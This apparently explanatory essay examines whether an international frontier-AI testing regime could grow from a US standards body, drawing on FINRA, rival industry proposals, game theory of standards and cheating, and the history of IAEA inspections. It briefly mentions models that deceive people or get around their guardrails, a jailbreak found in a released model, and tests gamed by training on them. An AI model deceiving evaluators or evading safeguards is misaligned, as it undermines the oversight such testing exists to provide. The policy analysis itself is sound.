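# Can international agreement on testing frontier AI follow a national standards body?

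## The proposal to start with a national body and agree internationally later

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers test them before release for abilities that could cause great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. A model released in one country can do damage in others, so governments have a reason to agree on how to run these tests and what to do about a model that fails them.

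On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a route to international agreement on testing frontier AI. The United States would set up a body to test frontier models, and he hoped other countries would then reach a consensus on the most serious risks. Whether an international agreement can develop from a national body in this way depends largely on what "follow" means here, and on how much two countries have to settle before they can agree about testing.

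### The essay of July 2026

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argues that competition between companies and between countries is so intense that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He proposes a US standards body, which could be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation, funded by an industry to make and enforce rules for its members. His example of the latter is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that independent members should hold the majority and that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year. Industry would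 provide most of the funding, which would need to be substantial because the body needs scarce specialists and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

The standards body first chooses benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score, and sets minimum scores on them. A model that reaches the minimum counts as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not others can download it. Models that score lower are exempt. Developers of frontier models then voluntarily submit each new model for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous ability in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is at stake. It also looks for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its guardrails.

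Hassabis wants the body to renew these tests often, perhaps every quarter to begin with, and to drop those on which models already score near the maximum. Developers would help write the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret. Secrecy would help because a developer that has the questions can train a model on them, which makes the score a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere.

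Once the protocol has proved "effective and robust", review becomes mandatory, and a frontier model has to pass before its developer may deploy it in the US market. Hassabis says that this could happen quickly, but he does not say what would count as proof or who would judge it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs the science at the safety non-profit LawZero, saw the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but asked for a precise roadmap to a mandatory scheme, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Hassabis also writes that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers if things became serious enough.

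Hassabis covers the international step in two sentences. In one, he calls the US effort a "strong starting point" for shared international standards. In the other, he writes that "ideally" it would spur the international community to a consensus on managing the most serious risks, while everyone gets access to the benefits. He names no forum, no date and no government to approach first, and the only reason he gives for other countries to join is that the technology will affect the whole planet. The consensus he hopes for may not be about testing. Governments could, for example, agree to warn each other of accidents but still test models in quite different ways.

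Hassabis's essay expresses only a hope that the international community will follow, though The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that it would "need to follow suit". He has gone further outside the essay. He briefed European officials before publishing it, according to Axios. In October he told a conference in Dublin that the world would eventually need some sort of international standards body, as The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported. At the end of November he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, according to the Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). But he does not explain in any of these remarks, as reported, how an American testing body would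 become an international arrangement or contribute to one.

### The brokers' regulator and the aviation regulator

FINRA is a private, not-for-profit corporation that does a regulator's work. Congress chose this arrangement in the 1930s, when it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, but kept the industry's own bodies to work under it. FINRA's chief executive described the controls on FINRA in *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets* (Cook, 2023). Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from member firms. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and it carries out more than 40 inspections and reviews of FINRA a year. Firms can eventually appeal FINRA's enforcement decisions to the SEC and then to the federal courts. Fees from members and users fund FINRA. Any broker-dealer that sells securities to the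 American public must join, and FINRA examines each member at least once every four years and can suspend or ban it. FINRA (2026) counted 3,184 member firms in 2025.

FINRA relies largely on compulsion. A broker who dislikes it can't resign and carry on selling to the public, whereas a laboratory in Hassabis's voluntary stage could simply stop sending models. Losing any one member would also do more harm to a body with a handful of paying members than to one with three thousand. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, therefore want every agreement to tie a company's money to access to its models over several years, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. Federal oversight could also drop out of the model. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning by the autumn lacked it, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI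 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

FINRA's record of regulating brokers is disputed. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said the fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Kahn also reports a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it isn't disinterested, but Bennett's criticism also suggests that FINRA is lenient. Nguyen and colleagues raise an older worry about credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis.

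A more basic difficulty for international agreement is that FINRA's authority comes from American law and covers firms that do business in the United States. FINRA is a precedent for one government relying on an industry body that it supervises, but it doesn't show how a second government might come to rely on the same body. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national-security asset. Tests of frontier models soon would, and governments are slow to share such information.

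Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published a rival plan five weeks earlier. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aeroplanes and takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his pattern. Models above a set amount of training computation would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or deter the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* puts the difference from Hassabis in terms of the referee: Amodei wants a federal agency that can stop a release from the first day, and Hassabis wants an industry-funded body whose reviews harden into law later. (Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked for a US-led forum on the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

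The contrast is a little too sharp, because the detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay allows that policymakers might begin with a lighter regime and tighten it as models and evaluators improve. It also includes a version in which the agency has to go to court to impose any penalty. By the end of November, however, Amodei had suggested that the government should have authority to block training as well as releases, according to Ya Libnan's reprint. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called that plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. In July, by Kahn's account, Sacks had thought that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. Hassabis's softer design therefore has the easier path in Washington. But a foreign government that copied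 it in its first stage would only be making a request to companies, while one that copied Amodei's agency would be setting a condition of release.

Amodei says more than Hassabis about other countries. He wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their rules on AI risk so that a company can meet compatible standards everywhere. Over time, membership should become more attractive and exclusion a greater disadvantage. Like Hassabis, he writes "ideally" when he discusses the whole world joining, but he gives governments a motive to join, which Hassabis does not. The drawback is that the agreement would begin among countries already inclined to agree, and would deny supplies to some of the countries that build powerful models, China above all.

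### How a test becomes a decision

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. To measure how good a model is at hacking, for example, an evaluator might build 50 practice networks with known weaknesses, give the model the usual software tools, and count the networks it breaks into. If it breaks into 22, its score is 44%.

A test result alone does not decide whether a model may go on sale. Someone must first set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a rule or a company's policy requires further measures. The rule might be, for instance, that a model that breaks into half of the networks may not be sold without extra protections. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about how much worse off the world would be with such a model in it, given what attackers can already do, and that judgement cannot come from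 the test. The minimum scores in Hassabis's essay serve only to determine which models are reviewed. Hassabis says that a frontier model would have to pass, but he gives no passing mark. Anthropic's framework uses size to decide who is covered. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

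A score still has error when it is judged against a threshold. With only 50 networks, a result of 44% is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 58%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a fresh set of networks, the same model could easily score on the other side of the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues complain that evaluators often don't report this uncertainty, and they say there is "no settled science" of frontier assessment.

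Elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training, can change the score much more. A model might have a one-in-ten chance of breaking into any given network on a single attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt per network will record a success rate of about 10%. If a second evaluator allows ten independent attempts and counts a network as broken when any of them works, the expected rate is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. With a threshold of 50%, the first evaluator would judge the model safe to sell and the second would judge it over the limit, even though neither made a mistake.

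The result also depends on which version of the model the evaluator tests. Testing with the mitigations (the protections built into a model) switched off measures what a thief or a clever user might get out of it, while testing with them on measures the product that customers receive. Weak elicitation mostly leads evaluators to underestimate a model. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit it. A government that wants to rely on someone else's test has to know which.

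A standards body may take part in four activities. Writing a standard means deciding what evaluators measure, how they measure it and what counts as a bad result. Running a test means applying the standard to a particular model. A country recognises a test when it accepts another country's result without repeating the test, and it enforces a result when it fines the developer or keeps the model off the market. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and disciplines them, all under the SEC's oversight. Hassabis's body would write standards and run tests, and its power to keep a model off the American market would presumably require a law. Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work further, with neutral funders paying for the specifications, industry paying for shared test equipment, and institutions with a record of public service doing the evaluations. Hassabis's essay doesn't discuss recognition,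 which may be what an international arrangement needs most.

### Six points to be agreed

Two governments may announce that they agree on testing frontier models and have settled hardly anything. A shared regime has to fix six points.

1. Which dangers the tests cover. Anthropic's list has biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the rest. Hassabis does not name automated research among his tests, so the two schemes could clear the same model after looking for different things.

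2. The threshold. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's mitigations) in Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026), and said that the same standard across the industry would all but stop new releases.

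3. The method. An evaluator who allows one attempt at each task and an evaluator who allows ten will report different abilities for the same model.

4. Timing and access. Hassabis would have developers hand over a model up to 30 days before release, while Nguyen and colleagues want access to internal models that a company has not deployed at all.

5. Who sees the results. An executive order told US agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, as Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes. A foreign government without clearance could not check what came out of it.

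6. What follows from a failure. Anthropic's options include fines, a ban on further releases until the developer puts things right and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Another country might do no more than publish a warning.

Hassabis's essay at least outlines most of these. He names the main dangers and the 30 days, sketches a method, and makes exclusion from the US market the eventual penalty for failure. He does not give a threshold for passing or say who would read the body's findings. OpenAI's framework, which came out eight days before Anthropic's, has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the framework gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing.

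One of his answers, held-out tests, may even make international agreement harder. These tests work because few people have seen them. If the American body shares them with evaluators in other countries, each new holder makes a leak more likely. If it doesn't share them, those countries can't repeat the tests and have to trust its results.

### Three meanings of "follow"

Other countries could copy an American body's standard, writing the same dangers, thresholds and methods into their own rules and testing models themselves. This would require little trust in Washington. But the agreement would be weaker than it looks, because two national evaluators could work from identical wording and still disagree about a model if they put different amounts of effort into elicitation. Every participating country would also need capable evaluators, and Nguyen and colleagues regard people who can test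 frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource of all.

Other countries could instead recognise the American body's results. Kahn compares this with medicines, where regulators in many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions when judging whether a drug is safe enough for their own markets. A country that did the same for AI would save the cost of testing and could still choose its own penalties. It would need confidence in the method and access to enough of the results to justify that confidence. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the arbiter of international standards. They advise reserving seats for allied governments from the start. If they are right, Hassabis's order of events would have to change, because some of the international bargaining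 would need to happen before the national body opens.

A treaty body could instead take over the work. Governments would then have to agree on a common text covering all six points, as well as who pays, who appoints the evaluators and whether evaluators may enter a laboratory in another country. Hassabis's remark in Dublin suggests something like this, but it is equally consistent with an international body that only writes standards and leaves the testing to national institutes.

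Foreign companies could comply with the American standard without their governments agreeing to it. If models had to pass the American test before they could be sold in the United States, a developer in Paris or Beijing that wanted American customers would have to submit its models. This could spread the standard widely. But, as Kahn observes, a sales requirement would not cover a model that a state builds for its own military or government use. The state would not need to sell such a model in the United States, and the model could still be a catastrophic danger to people everywhere.

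## Theory of when countries adopt another country's standard

A government considering a foreign test for AI models may worry that the test suits the other country's companies better than its own, and that the other country won't apply it honestly. Political scientists usually model these as separate problems with separate remedies. A dispute over which standard to use can end once one becomes the obvious choice, but even a well-written standard doesn't remove the temptation to cheat.

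### Disagreement over terms

Suppose countries A and B each have a draft standard for testing frontier models. A common standard would spare companies a second round of tests and let each government interpret the other's results. But each country would prefer that the common standard be its own draft, which its evaluators know and its companies already meet. The numbers below are only illustrative. A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

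| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's standard | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

If A has committed to its own standard, B gets 2 by following and 1 by refusing, so B follows. B also has no reason to cheat later, because dropping A's standard would reduce its payoff to 1. This is a coordination game in which the countries prefer different standards. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such arrangements self-enforcing, because a country that departs from one is immediately worse off, whether or not anyone retaliates. The two countries need only a focal standard, one that each expects the other to use.

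The focal standard may still suit one of the countries poorly. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991), argued that states dealing with international communications mostly faced this kind of problem. The Pareto frontier is the set of arrangements in which no state can do better unless another does worse. States wanted to reach the frontier but disagreed about which point on it to choose, and relative bargaining power mostly decided the choice. Where they only wanted to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone, as with the radio spectrum before the 1970s, there was little conflict. In radio broadcasting, however, power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles. The stronger states did as they pleased, and no international regime developed.

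Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, Axios notes. But Krasner's evidence suggests that a dominant country that disagrees with others about principles may set terms for itself and get no international body.

Countries may also gain less from matching standards for AI than for other technologies. Railways with different gauges can't share trains, but AI models from different companies rarely have to work together, as Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. Matching standards would mostly save countries duplicate testing, and regulators have tolerated a lot of that. For example, Büthe and Mattli (2010) describe in *Standards for global markets* how American and European participants agreed on a world crash-test dummy for side impacts in 2004, yet regulators on the two sides kept using different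 dummies and carmakers kept testing twice.

### Temptation to hide results

Now suppose A and B have agreed on the test. Each promises to run it on its own developers' models and to tell the other about dangerous results.

| | B reports bad results | B hides bad results |
|---|---|---|
| A reports bad results | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A hides bad results | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by hiding, because it keeps its best model on sale while it learns what is wrong with B's. B has the same incentive, so both hide and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they reported honestly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and wording the test better would not change any payoff in the table.

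Verification can help if two countries, A and B, deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each looks ten years ahead, and once either catches the other hiding results, both hide them from then on. If both report honestly, each gains 3 a year, or 30 in all. If A hides its results, it gains 4 a year until B catches it and 1 a year afterward. A gains 13 in all if B catches it after one year, so it does better by reporting honestly. If B takes eight years, A gains 34 and does better by hiding. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, calls the time it takes to catch a cheater the detection lag. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so even a one-year lag could cover the whole commercial life of a dangerous model.

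Of the six points to be agreed, the list of dangers and the threshold belong mainly to the coordination game. Governments will argue about them, but anyone can check whether a country's rules contain the agreed list and number. The method involves both games. Governments can bargain over its wording, but one that wants its national champion to pass can still cheat through weak elicitation. Timing and access are similarly divided, since governments can bargain over the number of days before release, but letting foreigners examine an unreleased model exposes secrets. Sharing results and acting on a failure are almost entirely prisoner's dilemmas. A country that holds back a dangerous model bears all of the commercial loss, even though its rivals also benefit from the added safety.

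Fearon objects to assigning whole subjects to one game or the other. He argues that nearly every agreement begins with bargaining over terms and then needs enforcement, and that the prospects for enforcement affect the bargaining. Governments that expect no deal to be enforceable have no incentive to negotiate seriously, since they can hold out forever or sign something they don't intend to keep. If he is right, countries can't safely leave verification until they have agreed on the tests.

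His model has a less obvious result about patience. A government that cares about the distant future is easier to hold to an agreement, but it also has more reason to hold out for better terms. Two states choose between two deals. The first state would get a share *x* of the benefits under the deal it prefers and a smaller share *y* under the deal that the other prefers. While they hold out, they lose *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> a year, and both discount the future at a yearly rate *r*. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay is

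(*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)]).

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and costs of 0.1 each, they wait two years on average at a discount rate of 10%, and four years at 5%. If the deals are further apart, at 0.7 and 0.3, the average wait at 5% is ten years. These figures suggest that a testing regime everyone expects to last will be harder to agree on, but they aren't forecasts, since real negotiators can usually find a compromise between two proposals.

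### First movers and large markets

In the coordination game, the country whose standard prevails gets 4 and the other gets 2. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, studied who moves first in setting standards for manufactured goods, most of which come from two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They argue that companies become first or second movers largely by accident, depending on how well their national standards system fits the international one. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli attribute influence over international standards to timely information and a single national voice, and deny that it follows from a state's economic power.

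The United States has lacked a single voice on standards. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) describes an American system of many separate organisations, mostly one for each sector, under a non-profit umbrella organisation. The European Commission, by contrast, can ask recognised European bodies for a standard that overrides national ones. Büthe and Mattli surveyed American and European manufacturers in 2001 and 2002, and large majorities in both groups expected more standards to be written internationally. Most of the Europeans welcomed this, while the Americans were almost evenly split.

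This supports a national testing body better than an appeal to American power does, because one body would let the United States present a single position. However, the evidence comes from organisations in which company experts write product standards by consensus, and governments are unlikely to let such experts set a threshold for biological weapons. Krasner's account, in which states bargain and power matters, seems to fit frontier AI testing better.

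Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), also treats power as the main factor, and measures it by the size of a country's market. When the United States and the European Union agree on a rule, he argues, it tends to become the global one. When they disagree, each recruits allies and rival standards result. Anu Bradford's "Brussels effect" doesn't require governments to agree. Companies follow European rules outside Europe because making one product for every market is cheaper than making several versions. Büthe and Mattli likewise argue that a regulator with the most desirable market can set a world standard, provided that making a single product is cheaper.

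Frontier AI only partly meets that condition. Training a second model for a second market would be very expensive, so a test that forced a developer to change its training could alter the product everywhere. But a developer can cheaply delay a release in one country or add filters there, so a rule about when and how to release a model may affect only the country that sets it.

### Trade law and the meaning of "international standard"

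The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members to base technical regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. Büthe and Mattli credit the agreement with speeding up the shift from national to international standards. Roberts and Ziosi consider it less important. Article 2.4 lets a government depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, and they note that countries' standards diverge in practice.

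The agreement lists national security among the legitimate objectives, and a government could easily cite it for tests of hacking or biological weapons. Kerry has a related worry about American policy, which reserves a leading role for the federal government in national security standards. He wants officials to tie that role to concrete needs such as defence procurement, because a broad reading would erode the commitment to standards that experts and companies write by consensus. The trade agreement may not apply at all, since it covers products and a model that customers use over the internet is arguably a service.

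The definition of an international standard also matters. ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", and Roberts and Ziosi use that narrow definition. They contrast it with Büthe and Mattli's broader definition, which includes any expert body's rules that govern a product's quality or performance in law or in practice. An American test that every major developer took would meet only the broader definition.

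The WTO agreement describes an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. An American organisation under federal oversight wouldn't meet that description, so other governments would have no duty under the agreement to use its tests. ISO could adopt the tests, but it may be the wrong place for them. After 50 interviews with standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the traditional bodies should deal with well-established problems and leave fast-moving technical specifications to newer institutions. Their case study was bias in language models, but slow procedures would be at least as much of a problem for tests that change every quarter.

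### What market access is worth

The only motive that Hassabis gives foreign companies for submitting to an American body is access to the American market, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* observes. A company that cares only about money will comply if

US sales × profit margin × share of those sales lost by refusing > cost of complying.

For example, a foreign developer with US sales of $2 billion a year and a 30% margin would lose $600 million a year in profit if refusing to comply shut it out of the US market. If complying cost it $100 million a year in staff time, delayed releases and changes to its models, it would comply, and would keep complying unless its US sales fell below about $333 million a year.

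Suppose instead that a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and earns $20 million a year from American customers at the same margin. It has $6 million at stake, less than even a $15 million compliance bill. It might not lose the whole $6 million either, because Americans could still download the model and run it themselves. The news site TechCentral points out that no authority can recall published weights. Washington could forbid American cloud companies to offer the model, but much of the lost profit would then be theirs rather than the developer's.

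These sums are invented, and real developers would consider other things too. A company that hopes to grow in the United States would count future sales. Hassabis also expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. But a Chinese developer would have to hand an unreleased model to a body that answers to the American government, and Beijing might forbid that regardless of how much the developer would earn. Some developers also publish weights on principle. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, according to TechCentral.

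During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a company that refuses the test loses no sales, so the left side of the inequality is zero. Prestige would have to be the only reason to comply. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission quoted by TechCentral, says comparable international bodies worked because those who didn't comply faced real penalties. Once the test is mandatory, the market condition should strongly influence commercial developers with large American sales. It would have little effect on developers that give powerful models away, unless their governments also had something to lose, as they would under proposals to certify whole jurisdictions.

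### Whether a national start helps

A national body needs the consent of only one government. It can gather scarce evaluators in one place and discard tests that don't work before anyone has to defend them in a negotiation. If it succeeds, other countries have a working example to copy, which is about as strong a focal point as a standard can be. If Fearon is right that governments bargain seriously only when they believe a deal can be enforced, a national body that had shown how outsiders can test a model reliably would also make serious bargaining more likely.

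The opposing argument is that national institutions become harder to change over time. In the coordination game, B gets 2 points by following A and 1 by carrying on alone. Suppose that B has meanwhile hired its own evaluators and passed its own law, and would now lose 1.5 points by switching. Following A would then leave it with only 0.5 points, so the two countries end up with rival standards, even though both would have preferred a common one at the start.

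Other governments already have their own efforts under way. Britain has UK AISI, and ITPro reports that China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. European standards bodies are writing standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Kerry fears a "standardization arms race" if the United States and Europe start to steer standards as China does. Lopsided agreements are also harder to enforce in Fearon's model, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. TechCentral raises a related political objection, that no African government would have a voice in a body that decides which models reach African markets.

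For the content of the tests, the case for starting nationally is stronger, at least for now. Evaluators are still finding out what works, and a country that copies a test this year can easily drop it next year. That case weakens as governments write particular tests into law, which makes them harder to drop. This is a further reason to give allied governments seats from the start, as Nguyen and colleagues advise. But starting nationally does very little to settle how bad results are reported and acted on, because a country can test its own companies well and still have no way to know whether a rival reports its results honestly.

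Game theory can't supply the payoffs, and Fearon complains that most of the real argument in this kind of analysis is about what they are. Suppose that two governments value an unrestrained race at 3 each and honest reporting by both at 2. They would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer to keep hiding results, and no inspectorate could help, because neither would want the agreement it was meant to protect. A serious accident or a new government might change those values. Game theory also can't determine the detection lag, which depends on whether and how quickly an outsider can distinguish an honest test from a half-hearted one.

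## How nuclear inspection became international

International inspectors took over some of their first nuclear inspections from a national government. In the 1950s the United States claimed a right to inspect the reactors and fuel it supplied to other countries. In the 1960s it began to hand those inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. This resembles the move from national to international oversight that Hassabis hopes for in AI, but the two stages overlapped, because governments were already negotiating the IAEA's founding text while the United States was signing its first supply agreements.

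### The attempt to begin with a world authority

Governments tried the opposite order first. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, describes the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946 on behalf of the United States. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would take control of the world's uranium. It could punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. (Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and worked at the Agency until 1981, so he writes as an insider.)

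The Soviet Union replied within days by proposing the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to accept foreign control while the Americans still had their bombs, whereas the Americans would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. In any case, Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed national reports and inspections much like those that most countries accepted twenty years later, except that they would also have applied to the two superpowers. The United States and its allies rejected them as inadequate. The UN commission gave up at the end of 1949, after 200 sessions.

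The United States meanwhile tried to manage without an agreement. A 1946 law barred it from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective international safeguards existed. It also joined Britain and Canada in buying up nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and American companies began to fear that British and Canadian competitors would take their markets.

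### Reactors in exchange for inspection

President Eisenhower proposed a new approach, Atoms for Peace, on 8 December 1953. Under his plan, the nuclear powers would put some of their fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, into a common pool, and a new agency would make it available for peaceful uses. Congress loosened the law on nuclear exports in 1954. In May 1955 the United States signed its first agreement under the new law, with Turkey, and by the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries.

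A typical recipient got a research reactor, fuel and training. In return, it promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and to let American inspectors check. The inspections covered only what the United States had supplied, so a country that built a second reactor from its own designs and uranium did not have to let the Americans inspect it. Most of the agreements also provided for the IAEA to take over the inspections eventually. The United States had therefore planned for international inspection before there was an agency that could carry it out.

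Competition among suppliers limited the conditions any one of them could impose. By 1968 the Soviet Union had signed agreements with 26 countries. It required a peaceful-use pledge and the return of used fuel, which contains plutonium, but it did not require inspections. Canada insisted on safeguards when it negotiated a uranium sale to France, and the talks collapsed. In 1963 South Africa sold France uranium without safeguards, at a third of the price Canada had quoted. In the mid-1950s, American officials had considered whether to abandon Atoms for Peace because it could spread the means of making weapons. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission said they should not. As Fischer summarises the American view, withdrawal would only have left nuclear exports to suppliers who worried less about weapons.

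### What the IAEA's Statute allowed

When the Soviet Union dismissed the proposed agency in 1954, the United States said it would go ahead anyway. It drafted a statute with Britain, France, Canada and four other uranium producers: Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. They planned to agree on the text and set up the agency before inviting other countries. But the Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, and Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India followed in February 1956, so the sceptics were involved while the text could still be changed.

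Negotiations considerably changed the draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. India devised the formula for seats on the Board of Governors, which holds most of the Agency's power. The formula gave lasting seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, in the world as a whole and in each region. The Soviet Union secured a requirement that the Agency report security questions to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Eighty-one countries approved the Statute in October 1956.

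The inspection clauses came from the United States, which modelled them on its bilateral agreements. They let the Agency examine the design of a nuclear plant, require records and reports, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". If the Board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it must report the breach to the Security Council. These clauses went from American to international use almost unchanged, which is good evidence for starting AI testing with a national body.

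However, these powers applied to very little. A country that joined the IAEA had to pay its dues but did not have to accept inspections. Article III.A.5 of the Statute (reproduced in the safeguards glossary, IAEA 2022) covers only items supplied through the Agency and activities that governments ask it to inspect. India also secured wording that limited the Agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement".

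Eisenhower's pool of nuclear material was supposed to make the Agency a major supplier, and so give it inspections to carry out, but the Agency never became one. Many members of Congress preferred that the United States supply other countries directly, because it could then choose who received American material and have American inspectors watch it. Importing countries mostly found it simpler to buy from the manufacturer. For several years, these direct deals deprived the Agency of the supply agreements it needed to build up its inspections.

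### Handing over the American inspections

The Agency had trouble getting permission to begin inspections. In June 1958 its Board rejected, by 17 votes to 6, a Soviet-backed Indian proposal to put off creating a safeguards division. Canada and Japan then arranged a test case. Canada in effect donated uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and in January 1959 the Board approved inspections for it. The first general rules followed in 1961 and applied only to small reactors. A country could reject an individual inspector, and normally received at least a week's notice, including the inspector's name. The Agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. The United States opened four of its reactors so the inspectors could practise on different designs.

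Japan had asked as early as 1958 for the IAEA to take over the American inspections on its territory, and the United States agreed, once the Agency was ready. On 23 September 1963 the two governments and the IAEA signed an agreement covering all nuclear plants and fuel of American origin in Japan, including two large reactors and 11 smaller installations. Britain made the same arrangement for the power reactor it was building at Tokai.

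The United States then decided to insist on IAEA inspections in all new or amended agreements, except those with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. According to Fischer, every partner except Japan at first objected strenuously, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. The partners gave way because many agreements were coming up for amendment and they still depended on American supplies. The national inspectorate became international largely because the supplier had strong leverage over its customers and was willing to use it.

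The Soviet Union's change of mind in 1963 also helped. It had sided with India against strong safeguards, but its ambassador then startled the Board by saying that safeguards had always been the Agency's most important task. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French participant in the Statute negotiations, attributed the change to the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme, which would mean that Moscow came to support inspection because it wanted West Germany inspected. He adds that the Soviet Union must have regretted helping China towards a bomb.

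By June 1970 the IAEA's Board had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 78 reactors and four other plants. The Agency's safeguards budget had risen from $354,000 in 1965 to $1.27 million. But inspectors still followed particular items, and this could fail when a country needed fewer imports. The Agency knew how much fuel went into Pakistan's Karachi power reactor as long as Canada supplied it, but not once Pakistan could make its own. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that inspectors could not rule out diversion there or at a reactor in India. Both countries later accepted additional measures.

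### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect on 5 March 1970, closed this gap for the countries that joined it. Those without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to civil nuclear energy and provided for the fullest possible exchange of technology. All parties, including the nuclear powers, agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

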